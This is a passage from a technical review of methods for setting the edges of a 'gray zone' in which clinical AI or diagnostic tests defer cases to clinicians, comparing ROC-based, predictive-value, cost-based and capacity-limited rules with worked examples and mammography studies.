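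A shortcut in the last step can make the gray zone miss these limits. Landsheer converts the two likelihood ratios into the one sensitivity and one specificity that would together satisfy both, then places the edges where the test reaches those values. He considers the difference from using the likelihood ratios directly to be small. In the two-curve example, suppose the hospital wants an NPV of 99% and a PPV of 50%. Using the likelihood ratios directly puts the edges at 0.46 and 1.40, which meet both limits exactly. The shortcut puts them at 0.61 and 1.27, which lowers the NPV to 98.8% and the PPV to 46%. Both fall short because the shortcut's sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 90% would meet the limits only if the test reached them at the same cut-off, and this test reaches them at different ones.

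### When prevalence decides the edges

Sometimes no edge exists because no cut-off meets the limit. For the three childhood infection tests, Shinkins required a risk of at most 10% after a rule-out, but the lowest risks at any cut-off were 22%, 25% and 34%. The method therefore ruled out nobody, and the gray zones contained 83% to 93% of the children. The two-graph ROC had given a lower edge for every test, but "no solution" is the better answer here because these tests alone can't rule out a serious infection.

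The dependence on an assumed prevalence is a weakness, though. In *Comparing Methods for Identifying an Intermediate Range of Test Result*, a poster about the same children, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues put the upper edge for procalcitonin, another marker of infection, at 0.44. The thesis puts it at 2.90 for the same required PPV of 90%. The thesis probably used the prevalence among all the children, 45%, while the poster used the prevalence among those who had the procalcitonin test, 58%. The required likelihood ratio is 11.1 at a prevalence of 45% and 6.4 at 58%, and the test reaches nearly 7 at a cut-off of 0.45. If so, the choice of which children to count changed the edge more than sixfold.

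Limits on predictive values can also be much too easy to meet. Suppose a hospital uses the two-curve test with required predictive values of 95% on both sides. If half its patients have the disease, the zone runs from 0.09 to 1.91 and the system defers 43% of them. At 10% prevalence, the zone runs from 1.90 to 3.21 and the system defers only 7%. But out of every 1,000 patients, it now rules out 46 of the 100 who have the disease. The NPV is still 95% because 920 patients get a negative verdict in total. An NPV of 95% is easy to reach here because 90% of the patients are healthy to begin with. A hospital with a low prevalence should check the sensitivity as well, whichever limit it started from.

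### The uncertain interval

Landsheer's uncertain interval limits how informative the scores inside the zone may be, but not how many errors occur outside it. The interval is built around the point where the score distributions of patients with and without the disease cross. The user treats this point as a cut-off and calculates sensitivity and specificity using only the patients inside a candidate interval. If both are 0.50, half the classifications in each group are wrong. Only a very narrow interval meets that standard, so Landsheer allows both values to reach 0.55 by default, or 0.60 for a wider zone.

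For the two-curve test, a limit of 0.55 gives an interval of 0.80 to 1.20 and defers 10% of each group. A limit of 0.60 gives an interval of 0.59 to 1.41 and defers 20%. In the prostate cancer data, the default limit deferred 143 of the 380 men. A cut-off at the crossing point would have classified 55% of those men correctly, while 87% of the verdicts for the other men were correct. The single cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, the usual criterion, classified 75% of all the men correctly.

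The uncertain interval is usually but not always narrow. It deferred more of the same men than the two-graph ROC with 90% limits, which deferred 120. In some samples no interval meets the conditions, mostly when the test is strong and few patients score near the crossing point. In Landsheer's simulations this happened in up to 49% of samples for the strongest tests and in 5% to 13% of samples for the two-curve test.

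A larger problem for an automatic system is that the user can't specify how safe its verdicts will be. An interval that contains the least informative scores may leave far too many missed cases below it. Clinicians also seem to prefer thresholds for ruling disease in and out. In Shinkins's survey on guidance for suspected appendicitis, 117 of 150 general practitioners chose such thresholds over a range of results marked as uninformative.

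### The three methods on the same patients

Landsheer compared the methods on 209 women, 75 of whom carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The test measured creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle into the blood, and had an AUC of 0.87. The limits were 95% sensitivity and specificity for the two-graph ROC, 95% predictive values for Coste and Pouchot's method, and 0.60 for the uncertain interval. "Yield" is the share of all 209 women who got a correct verdict.

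| Method | Deferred | Accuracy among the rest, as printed | Yield, as printed | Accuracy and yield, corrected | Carriers missed, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-graph ROC | 53% | 89% | 42% | no change | 4 |
| Coste and Pouchot | 42% | 89% | 51% | 91% and 53% | 7 |
| Uncertain interval | 20% | 85% | 68% | 89% and 71% | 11 |

The correction is necessary because the article's table appears to have sensitivity and specificity swapped in two rows. The preset sensitivity for Coste and Pouchot's method was 91%, and sensitivity among the women with a verdict cannot be higher than that, yet the table gives 95%. Swapping the two columns back in those rows makes all the figures fit. The article's text also mistakenly gives the uncertain interval's values for Coste and Pouchot's method. The last column of the table above follows from the corrected figures.

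A single cut-off would have classified 83% of the women correctly. After the correction, the uncertain interval's classifications are about as accurate as those of the two-graph ROC, and it defers fewer than half as many women. Accuracy, however, gives equal weight to missed carriers and false alarms, and the uncertain interval misses 11 carriers, compared with 4 for the two-graph ROC. The two-graph ROC avoids those misses by deferring 65% of the women who are not carriers, most of whom the test would have classified correctly. Landsheer also found that Coste and Pouchot's method did not meet its own limits here, with a PPV of 90% and a risk of 7% after a rule-out. This is as one would expect from its shortcut through sensitivity and specificity.

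The heart patients show the same trade-off. Ozturk and colleagues deferred only 40 patients with the uncertain interval, against 220 with Coste and Pouchot's wider gray zone. Accuracy among the remaining patients was 80% and 82% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the published figures, however, the uncertain interval missed 27 cases of no-reflow and gave 65 false alarms, while the wider zone missed 9 and gave 42. The wider zone therefore avoided 41 errors by deferring 180 more patients, or one error for every four or five extra deferrals. That may be worthwhile if the extra care is inexpensive, but the two accuracy figures are not enough to decide.

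### The Safety-Aware ROC

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, from February 2026, introduces the newest of these methods, the Safety-Aware ROC, which was designed for AI. Clinicians specify a minimum PPV and a minimum NPV, and a program then goes through every score in a local dataset. The upper edge of the gray zone is the lowest cut-off at which the scores above it, taken together, meet the minimum PPV. The lower edge is the highest cut-off at which the scores below it, taken together, meet the minimum NPV. Each zone's part of the ROC curve is shown in a different color.

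Mathematically, this is Coste and Pouchot's method with the prevalence taken from the dataset. With a minimum NPV of 99% and a minimum PPV of 50%, the two-curve test has the same edges as before, 0.46 and 1.40. The practical advantage is that clinicians can fix any two of the PPV, the NPV and the deferral rate, and the program finds the best achievable value of the third. They can also assign a value to each outcome, including deferral, and the program finds the edges with the highest total value. In one such test, where missing any cancer was unacceptable, the best solution was to rule out nobody.

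In real data the PPV doesn't rise smoothly with the cut-off, and it may meet the minimum at one cut-off but fall below it at a higher one. An edge set at the lowest cut-off that meets the minimum is therefore more likely than others to have met it by chance.

The researchers also propose a single number for the size of the zone, the Gray Zone Area:

The Gray Zone Area is the share of healthy patients who score at or above the lower edge, multiplied by the share of diseased patients who score below the upper edge.

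The Gray Zone Area is the area of a rectangle in the top left corner of the ROC plot. With the two-graph edges of 0.355 and 1.645, the example test has a Gray Zone Area of 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13, while its deferral rate is 31%. The area ignores prevalence, and because it is a product, it can be small even when many patients are deferred. If a system ruled in 95% of diseased patients but ruled out nobody, the area would be 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, yet nearly all the healthy patients would still go to a clinician. The researchers plot both measures, but the deferral rate is the one to use for planning staff time.

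### Two mammography systems

The same study applied the method to two commercial AI systems for detecting breast cancer, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Both scored the same 1,000 screening mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, 400 with cancer and 600 without. The first system had the higher AUC, 0.928 against 0.882, but when the required NPV was 100%, it could rule out only 167 mammograms, while the second ruled out 290. Neither system ruled out a mammogram with cancer, but how certain we can be that this would hold for new mammograms depends on the number of cancers tested.

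The AUC failed to predict this because it is an average over all 400 cancers, and each cancer contributes the share of healthy mammograms that score below it. The number of mammograms that a system can rule out without missing a cancer depends only on the cancer with the lowest score. In the first system 28% of healthy mammograms scored below that cancer, and in the second 48% did. If one cancer moved from the top of a system's ranking to the bottom, the AUC would drop by at most 1/400, or 0.0025, but the system could no longer rule out any mammograms without missing a cancer.

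The comparison is also fragile. The 95% interval for the difference of 123 mammograms ran from 87 to 150, but the researchers caution that their resampling may not capture all the instability at such extreme scores. At looser limits, with required predictive values below 95%, the first system had the advantage, as its gray zone shrank faster than the second system's. Neither system is safer at every limit, and a hospital that can tolerate a few missed cases might well choose the one with the higher AUC.

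The systems often disagreed about which healthy mammograms to rule out. Together they ruled out 330 of the 600. Both ruled out 127, the first alone ruled out 40, and the second alone ruled out 163 that the first had left in its gray zone. The researchers suggest using the second system to rule out cases and the first to sort the rest. This seems sensible, although either system could then wrongly rule out a cancer.

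Simulations in the study gave a similar result without depending on one or two unusual images. Two artificial models had practically the same AUC of 0.960, but at the strictest limit, the Gray Zone Area was 0.709 for the model with widely spread, overlapping scores and 0.344 for the one with compact, well-separated scores. Two weaker models, with AUCs below 0.8, were each still useful at one end of the scale, one for ruling disease in and the other for ruling it out.

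The edges cannot be transferred directly to ordinary screening, because cancer is far rarer there than in this dataset, where its prevalence is 40%. A PPV of 95% in this dataset corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 28.5. At a prevalence of 1%, the lowest the researchers simulated, the same likelihood ratio gives a PPV of 22%.

### Average risk and risk at the edge

Coste and Pouchot's method and the Safety-Aware ROC both limit the average risk in each outer zone, but some patients in a zone have a higher risk than its average. Those just below the gray zone's lower edge have the highest risk of all patients with a negative verdict.

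*R/greyzone.R*, which implements Coste and Pouchot's method, includes an invented dataset that illustrates this. It has 250 healthy and 250 diseased patients with scores from 1 to 5.

| Score | Healthy | Diseased | Risk at this score | Risk at this score or lower | Risk at this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 25% | 18% | 60% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 28% | 72% |
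| 4 | 34 | 65 | 66% | 38% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 99% | 50% | 99% |

Suppose the limits are a risk of at most 20% after a rule-out and at least 80% after a rule-in. By the cumulative columns, the system can rule out scores 1 and 2 and rule in scores 4 and 5, so only a score of 3 is gray. But a patient with a score of 2 has a 25% risk and one with a score of 4 has a 66% risk, so neither meets the relevant limit. These scores fall outside the gray zone only because the cumulative columns average their risks with those of patients with more extreme scores.

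The notes in the code describe the same difference using likelihood ratios. A cumulative likelihood ratio compares how often diseased and healthy patients score at or beyond a cut-off, while a score-specific ratio compares how often they have one particular score. For a score of 4, the cumulative ratio is 165 ÷ 35 = 4.7 and the specific ratio is 65 ÷ 34 = 1.9. The specific ratio is the relevant one for a clinician, who knows the patient's actual score.

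In the two-curve example, the gap is wide. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. In the last row, the limits of 1% and 50% apply to the patients at each edge.

| Rule | Edges | Deferred | Missed | False alarms | Risk just below the lower edge | Risk just above the upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-graph ROC, 95% | 0.355 and 1.645 | 311 | 5 | 45 | 3.0% | 29% |
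| Uncertain interval, 0.60 | 0.59 and 1.41 | 199 | 8 | 71 | 4.7% | 20% |
| NPV 99%, PPV 50%, on average | 0.46 and 1.40 | 240 | 6 | 73 | 3.6% | 20% |
| The same limits at the edges | −0.20 and 2.10 | 557 | 1 | 16 | 1% | 50% |

When the limits apply to averages, a patient who scores just above 1.40 gets a positive result under a policy that requires a PPV of 50%, even though that patient's risk is 20%. Applying the limits at the edges of the gray zone prevents this but more than doubles the number of deferred cases.

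A limit on the average error rate also lets the edge move for reasons unrelated to the patients near it. Suppose the clinic starts testing another 1,000 people, all healthy and all with scores far below zero. The NPV improves, so the lower edge can rise from 0.46 to 1.08 before the NPV falls below 99% again. The system now misses 18 diseased patients instead of 6. A patient scoring just under 1.08 has a risk of about 12%, higher than before the test, but still gets a negative result. This is a concern wherever an AI reads many obviously normal images.

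The gap also exists in real data. In the antisynthetase syndrome model described earlier, from *A multivariable probability score integrating routine immunoassay results for the immunological assessment*, the lowest zone includes predicted risks up to 25%, but the average prediction within it was 5.4%. If the predictions are accurate, patients near the top of the zone have more than four times the zone's average risk.

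The right kind of limit depends on its purpose. If a hospital only needs to cap the total number of missed cases, it should limit the average risk after a rule-out. But if its clinicians have decided that any patient with a risk above 1% deserves another look, an average limit would wrongly rule out the patients between −0.20 and 0.46 in the example. A stricter average limit of 0.37% would prevent this by putting the lower edge at −0.20, where a 1% limit on individual risk would put it. Coste and Pouchot's limit of 0.1% for iron deficiency is therefore less extreme than it looks.

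Score-specific risks are harder to estimate, which is probably why cumulative ones are so common. Shinkins describes a study of fluid around the lungs that divided one test into as many as 12 categories. Some categories contained so few patients that the likelihood ratio fell where it should have risen. Fitting a smooth curve to all the scores, for instance by logistic regression, avoids these reversals, but then the estimated risk at the edge depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. Counting patients in a narrow band just inside the edge avoids that assumption but requires more data than most studies have. In the example, the band from 0.2 to 0.46 holds about 90 of 1,000 patients, of whom 2 or 3 are diseased, too few to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 4%.

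## How wide the gray zone should be for screening and for confirmation

A rule such as "no patient with a risk above 1% gets a negative verdict" needs a reason for the 1%. One way to choose the threshold is to weigh the harm from each kind of error against the burden of asking a clinician. Chow (1957) worked out this method for machines that read characters on documents such as checks and could reject ambiguous characters.

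### Edges from three costs

Let p be a patient's risk of disease according to a well-calibrated AI. A miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, a deferral costs D, and a correct verdict costs nothing. Assume for now that clinicians get every deferred case right. The expected costs for this patient are then

- for a rule-out, p × M
- for a rule-in, (1 − p) × F
- for a deferral, D.

Ruling a patient out carries no greater expected loss than deferring when p is at most D ÷ M. Ruling a patient in carries no greater expected loss than deferring when p is at least 1 − D ÷ F. Patients between these two risks belong in the gray zone. Only the ratios between D, M and F matter, so they don't need to be measured in money. If D is 1, then M is the number of deferrals a hospital would accept to prevent one miss.

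Under Chow's rule, when both errors cost 1 and deferral costs D, the zone runs from D to 1 − D. A deferral cost of 0.2 gives a zone from 20% to 80%. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, points out that Chow could use a single threshold only because he treated all errors alike. If the errors have different costs, each edge needs its own threshold.

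Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate follows from the deferral rates alone. Suppose D falls from 10% to 9% and 100 more patients enter the gray zone. Each would have had a 9% to 10% chance of a wrong verdict, so the AI would make 9 or 10 fewer errors. A hospital could forecast this without knowing anyone's diagnosis, but only if the AI's risk estimates are accurate.

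Calibration matters most near the edges. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, show that Chow's rule amounts to two ordinary cut-offs, so with an upper edge of 80%, patients with risks of 88% and 96% are treated the same way. An error at the edge, however, changes the policy without anyone deciding to. If the lower edge is 1% but patients with that stated risk really have a risk of 3%, the hospital is treating a miss as about 33 times as bad as a deferral, when it meant 100 times. Poor calibration can also waste clinicians' time. For one system in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the raw scores led to more deferrals than the calibrated ones at most deferral penalties.

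Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, recommend a separate threshold for each class when the probabilities are inaccurate. They classified crops in optical and radar images of farmland, and separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every deferral rate up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same images they used for the comparison, which favors the method with more thresholds to adjust.

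### When no gray zone is worth having

The lower edge must be below the upper edge, so D must be less than M × F ÷ (M + F). Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the same limit from the ROC curve. If the two errors are equally bad, a deferral must be less than half as bad as an error, because guessing at random would be right half the time.

If the expected loss from deferring a patient exceeds M × F ÷ (M + F), the best policy is to use a single cut-off at F ÷ (M + F) and defer nobody. That limit is the expected loss from either verdict for a patient exactly at the cut-off. A verdict has a lower expected loss for every other patient, so deferral would be worse for them too.

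### Two mirrored examples

In the screening example, a miss is 100 times as bad as a deferral because a cancer may grow undetected for years, and a false alarm is 5 times as bad. In the confirmation example, doctors already suspect the disease and the next step is a major operation, so a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a deferral. A miss is only 5 times as bad because the patient stays under observation and can have another test.

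| | Screening | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 100 | 5 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 5 | 100 |
| Best single cut-off | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Rule out at or below | 1% | 20% |
| Rule in at or above | 80% | 99% |
| Deferral cost at which the zone disappears | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Both zones are very lopsided. The screening zone extends less than 4 percentage points below the single cut-off and 75 points above it. The main worry in screening is a missed cancer, but the risk of a false positive can also justify a second look. A positive verdict for someone with a 30% risk is wrong 70% of the time, giving an expected loss of 3.5, compared with 1 for a second look.

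Each edge depends on only one kind of error. If the weight given to a miss doubles to 200, the lower edge drops to 0.5% and the upper edge stays at 80%. With a symmetrical margin around the cut-off, both edges move together. If the margin reached down to 1%, it would end at 8.5%, and the system would rule in many people who should have had a second look.

The difficult part is agreeing on how much harm each kind of error does. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the patient's risk and asking what ratio of harms would justify treatment. At a 20% risk, treatment is justified only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Clinicians can often judge whether it is without putting a number on either harm.

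The edges of a gray zone also show how bad each error is assumed to be compared with a deferral. Dividing 1 by the lower edge gives how many times as bad a miss is as a deferral, and dividing 1 by (1 − upper edge) gives the same ratio for a false alarm. The interval of 0.45 to 0.55 discussed earlier therefore makes sense only if each error is about 2.2 times as bad as a deferral, which few hospitals would accept for cancer.

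Asking clinicians how harmful each kind of error is can lead to a very different threshold from asking them for the threshold directly. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies of the risk at which health professionals would start tuberculosis treatment. In Rwanda the threshold they gave directly was 52.5%, but calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment gave 2.7% to 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh the direct threshold was 25% and the calculated one was 2.0% to 5.9%. One possible reason is that clinicians feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. A hospital that calculates the edges of its gray zone from harms should show them to clinicians before adopting them, because the clinicians may favor values that differ by a factor of ten.

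### Clinicians also make mistakes

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, studied a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and act on the result. The test can be wrong, unlike the clinicians in the examples so far. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing threshold", treat without testing above a "test-treatment threshold", and order the test only between the two.

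The same reasoning applies to a clinician who makes mistakes. Let a be the share of diseased patients the clinician misses and b the share of healthy patients the clinician calls diseased. The expected cost of a deferral rises from D to D + p × a × M + (1 − p) × b × F, and the edges become

- lower edge = (D + b × F) ÷ ((1 − a) × M + b × F)
- upper edge = ((1 − b) × F − D) ÷ ((1 − b) × F + a × M).

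When D is zero, these are Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. The table uses the costs from the two examples and assumes that a and b are equal.

| Clinician's error rate | Screening zone | Confirmation zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% to 80% | 20% to 99% |
| 10% | 1.7% to 24% | 76% to 98.3% |
| 20% | 2.5% to 12.5% | 87.5% to 97.5% |
| 30% | 3.5% to 7.5% | 92.5% to 96.5% |
| 40% | none | none |

If the clinician has an error rate of 10%, the upper edge for screening falls from 80% to 24%. For a person with a 50% risk, an automatic positive verdict has an expected loss of 2.5. Deferral has an expected loss of 6.25, made up of 1 for the clinician's time, 0.25 for possible false alarms and 5 for possible misses. Misses cause most of the drop in the upper edge, because the clinician will sometimes dismiss a cancer that the AI would have ruled in. If the clinician missed 10% of cancers but never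 raised a false alarm, the upper edge would still fall to 27%.

These formulas assume that the clinician is equally accurate at every score. Borderline cases may well be harder than average, and if so, the zone should be even narrower. The next section covers how to estimate a and b from a hospital's own data.

The harms of a wrong decision can move the gray zone a long way, as a South African study in the tuberculosis review shows. Clinicians decided what to do for imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, and the researchers used their choices to calculate when a rapid molecular test was worthwhile. For a stable hospital patient, it was worthwhile when the risk of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range was 0.08% to 23%. By these thresholds, at a risk of 50%, the stable patient should have the test and the unstable one should start treatment immediately.

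Both ranges are about equally wide when measured in odds, with an upper edge roughly 360 times the lower one. These thresholds leave out the cost and harm of testing itself, so the width depends only on the test's accuracy, and the patient's condition just shifts the range. De Rooij and colleagues point out that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile for patients just above the lower threshold.

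### Counting the patients

Hospitals more often start from limits on sensitivity and specificity than from costs. The next table applies such limits to the two-curve test. The screening program tests 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, and sets the lower edge at 99% sensitivity and the upper edge at 95% specificity. The confirmation clinic tests 1,000 patients, 40% of whom have the disease, and sets the lower edge at 95% sensitivity and the upper edge at 99% specificity.

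| | Screening | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | −0.326 and 1.645 | 0.355 and 2.326 |
| Ruled out | 3,686 (1 diseased) | 403 (20 diseased) |
| Deferred | 5,755 (35 diseased) | 442 (231 diseased) |
| Ruled in | 559 (64 diseased) | 155 (149 diseased) |
| NPV | 99.97% | 95% |
| PPV | 11% | 96% |

The screening program misses only one cancer but sends more than half of all participants to clinicians, who must review 164 cases for each cancer they could find.

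The edges of this policy's gray zone imply how bad each error is relative to a deferral. A person at the lower edge has a risk of 0.07%, so a miss must be about 1,400 times as bad as a deferral. A person at the upper edge has a risk of 3.5%, so a false alarm can be only slightly worse than a deferral. That may be right if a positive verdict leads to another image, but it would be absurd if the verdict led to surgery. The confirmation clinic's edges, at risks of about 15% and 90%, imply that a miss is 6 times as bad as a deferral and a false alarm 10 times as bad.

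If the screening program has the penalties from the earlier example, 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the edges of the gray zone should be at risks of 1% and 80%, which correspond to scores of 1.00 and 3.99.

| Screening policy | Deferred | Missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 4.8% | 0 | 42 | 356 | 5,990 |
| 99% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 5,755 | 1 | 495 | 8,330 |
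| Edges at 1% and 80% risk | 1,652 | 16 | fewer than 1 | 3,240 |

With these costs, the policy that misses only one cancer is worse than having no gray zone. Many people would object to a "best" policy that misses 16 cancers in 100, and they may be right, but their objection is to the cost of 100 assigned to a missed cancer. Moving the lower edge from 1.00 to −0.326 catches 15 more cancers, with about 310 extra deferrals for each. A program should decide whether catching one more cancer justifies that many deferrals before it writes 99% sensitivity into a protocol.

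### Why many screening systems use only a lower edge

In the cheapest policy above, the AI rules in disease for about 3 of the 10,000 people, because the disease is so rare in this population that only the most extreme scores reach a risk of 80%. An upper edge that decides so few cases is hardly worth validating, so a program can send everyone above the lower edge to a clinician.

A single cut-off also makes sense when ruling someone in has much the same consequences as deferring them. In screening, a positive verdict usually leads to a recall for further tests rather than treatment. If a recall is no worse than a deferral, the condition for a worthwhile gray zone is not met, and the best policy is a single cut-off at a risk of about 1%, with further examination for everyone at or above it.

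An upper edge is still useful if it changes how quickly someone gets attention. Van Wijk, Muller and Andrews (2026), in *Clinical utility and psychometric validity of the International Adjustment Disorder Questionnaire*, tried this with a questionnaire for adjustment disorder, an unusually severe reaction to a stressful event. They aimed for 95% sensitivity at the lower edge and 95% specificity at the upper one. On a scale of 0 to 24, a score above 7 meant closer monitoring and a score above 10 meant urgent clinical attention, though neither was a diagnosis.

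Among 653 South African employees who reported a stressful event, 86 met the questionnaire's criteria for a probable diagnosis of the disorder. Using the upper edge of the gray zone instead of 8.5, which seems to be the best single cut-off, removed 29 people without the disorder from the urgent list, but also 9 who had it. Those 9 would still be monitored, so this error is less serious than ruling them out. The accuracy is probably overstated, because the score and the diagnostic criteria both use answers to the same questionnaire.

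Whoever sets the upper edge of the gray zone therefore first has to know what a positive verdict will lead to. A PPV of 11% may be acceptable for a recall, even though 495 healthy people would be recalled, but it would be indefensible for an operation. The Safety-Aware ROC can give the same mammography system two policies, one with an NPV of at least 99% for screening and one with a PPV above 99% for specialist referrals.

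### What prevalence does to the edges

If a hospital sets the edges of its gray zone to reach a fixed sensitivity and specificity, the edges stay the same when prevalence changes, but the predictive values shift, as they did for ADNEX. Landsheer calculated that, for a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the risk of disease after a negative result is 0.6% at a prevalence of 10% and 32% at a prevalence of 90%.

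If the hospital fixes the predictive values instead, the edges of the gray zone have to move as prevalence changes. The next table lists Landsheer's likelihood ratios for a PPV and an NPV of 95%. The other columns show the results of applying them to the two-curve test.

| Prevalence | Ratio needed to rule in | Ratio needed to rule out | Edges | Deferred | Diseased patients ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
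| 10% | 171 | 0.47 | 1.90 and 3.21 | 7% | 46% |
| 20% | 76 | 0.21 | 1.09 and 2.75 | 23% | 18% |
| 50% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.09 and 1.91 | 43% | 3% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 0.013 | −0.75 and 0.91 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.006 | −1.21 and 0.10 | 7% | under 0.1% |

As prevalence falls, ruling in becomes harder and ruling out becomes easier, so both edges of the gray zone move up. The zone is narrow at both ends of the table because prevalence alone almost meets one of the two limits there.

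Edges based on costs, by contrast, stay at the same risks whatever the prevalence, because a 1% risk justifies the same action in any clinic. On the score scale, both edges shift by the same amount, rising by 0.35 in this test each time the odds of disease are halved. The number of deferrals can still change greatly. With the screening costs of 100 and 5, the system defers 17% of people at a prevalence of 1% and 60% at a prevalence of 10%, because many more of them have a risk above 1%. A program that starts inviting only high-risk people should therefore expect more deferrals, even though its deferral policy hasn't changed.

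The right prevalence is the one among the people who take the test. Landsheer notes that referral and patients' own decisions to seek help can bring it much closer to 50% than it is in the general population. Earlier steps also affect it. If the confirmation clinic received only the 559 people ruled in by the screening program above, its prevalence would be 11%, not 40%, and gray-zone edges calculated for 40% would be wrong.

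### When clinicians' time is limited

A hospital may not have enough staff to review every case in its ideal gray zone. Pietraszek found that the number of deferrals was very sensitive to the penalty assumed for each deferral, which is often hard to estimate, and proposed capping the deferral rate instead. If cases arrive at a constant rate, the cap is the number of cases clinicians can handle in a given period divided by the number that arrive in that period. The program then searches for the two edges of the zone that give the lowest penalty for errors without exceeding the cap.

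If the risks are calibrated, we can find the edges of the gray zone by raising the deferral cost in the original formulas until the number of deferrals fits clinicians' capacity. The next table shows the results for the 10,000 people in the screening example, assuming that a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 5, and clinicians make no mistakes.

| Cases clinicians can take | Deferral cost used | Gray zone | Missed | False alarms |
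|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1% to 80% | 16 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.9% to 63% | 25 | 2 |
| 500 | 3.6 | 3.6% to 27% | 37 | 24 |
| None | 4.8 | single cut-off at 4.8% | 42 | 356 |

The first 500 deferrals save the most, 4.4 each, by preventing about 330 false alarms and 5 misses compared with a single cut-off. The next 500 save 2.6 each, mostly by preventing misses, and the last 650 save 1.4 each. All three groups save more than the clinician's time, which costs 1 per deferral, so this hospital has a case for hiring. The table also shows what an extra reading is worth, which is hard to see from a deferral rate alone.

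As capacity falls, the upper edge of the gray zone should move much further than the lower edge. When capacity drops from no limit to 500 cases, the lower edge rises by less than 3 percentage points, while the upper edge falls by more than 50. But few people in a screening population have a risk above 27%, so most of the saved time comes from raising the lower edge.

Clinics receive more cases on some days than others, so a cap on deferred cases that works on average will leave a queue after a busy day. Adjusting the edges of the gray zone every day to clear the queue would give two people with the same score different results depending on when they came. It seems better to keep some of the clinicians' time in reserve.

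### Does screening need a wider zone?

In the two-curve test, whether the gray zone should be wider for screening or for confirmation depends on how the hospital sets the edges. A wider zone is often recommended for screening because missing a disease is so serious. As before, the prevalence is 1% in screening and 40% in confirmation.

| Basis for the edges | Screening zone | Deferred | Confirmation zone | Deferred |
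|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of 99% and 95%, reversed for confirmation | −0.33 to 1.64 | 58% | 0.36 to 2.33 | 44% |
| Costs of 100 and 5, reversed for confirmation | 1.00 to 3.99 | 17% | 0.51 to 3.50 | 53% |
| PPV and NPV of 95% | none | 0% | 0.36 to 2.16 | 41% |

In each of the first two rows, the zones for screening and confirmation are equally wide on the score scale and differ only in how many people fall inside them. A lower edge with 99% sensitivity falls in the middle of the healthy group's scores, and nearly everyone screened is healthy, so the deferral rate in screening is high. With edges based on costs, most healthy people score below the zone, so the rate is low. The last row has no zone because a program could rule out everyone and still have an NPV of 99%.

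The advice holds when a miss is far worse than a deferral. With the other harms weighted as before, a missed cancer would have to be as bad as about 830 deferrals before the screening program deferred as large a share of cases as the confirmation clinic. That ratio is believable if a deferral means a radiologist spends a minute on an image, but much less so if every deferral means a biopsy.

A screening program can give clinicians more cases to review than a clinic does, even with a lower deferral rate. With the cost-based edges, the screening program defers 17% of 10,000 people, or about 1,650, while the clinic defers 53% of 1,000 patients, or about 530. Clinicians find disease in one of every 20 people the screening program defers and in about two of every three the clinic defers.

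## Fitting the gray zone to the clinicians who receive the cases

The cost formulas in the previous section depend on the share of diseased patients the clinician misses (a) and the share of healthy patients the clinician calls diseased (b). The examples assumed that neither rate varies with the AI's score. A hospital that has kept its clinicians' past verdicts can instead measure both rates at different scores. It can then look for the scores at which clinicians are more often right than the AI, rather than those at which the AI is unsure.

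An AI's uncertainty about a case doesn't always show whether a clinician would do better on it. The AI is least sure about patients with a 50% risk, but if clinicians are right about only 45% of these patients, deferring them adds errors. Deferral can also remove errors among patients who wouldn't usually be called borderline, such as a group about whom the AI is 90% sure but clinicians are right 97% of the time.

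### Searching past reads for the best edges

The simplest method is to try many pairs of edges on old cases. For each pair, the hospital counts the AI's verdict on cases outside the zone and the clinician's recorded verdict on cases inside it, then keeps the pair with the best overall result. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, ran such a search on mammograms from the German screening program, where two radiologists read every exam. They tested the edges on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had supplied no data for developing the AI.

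Leibig and colleagues defined the candidate edges as in the two-graph ROC, with the lower edge at a given sensitivity of the AI and the upper edge at a given specificity. But they chose the percentages by the combined accuracy of the AI and the radiologist. They looked for the highest combined sensitivity that kept specificity from falling below the radiologist's own, and chose 97% sensitivity for the lower edge and 98% specificity for the upper edge.

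| At the two new sites | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy women ruled out by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI with a single cut-off | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gray zone, edges at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
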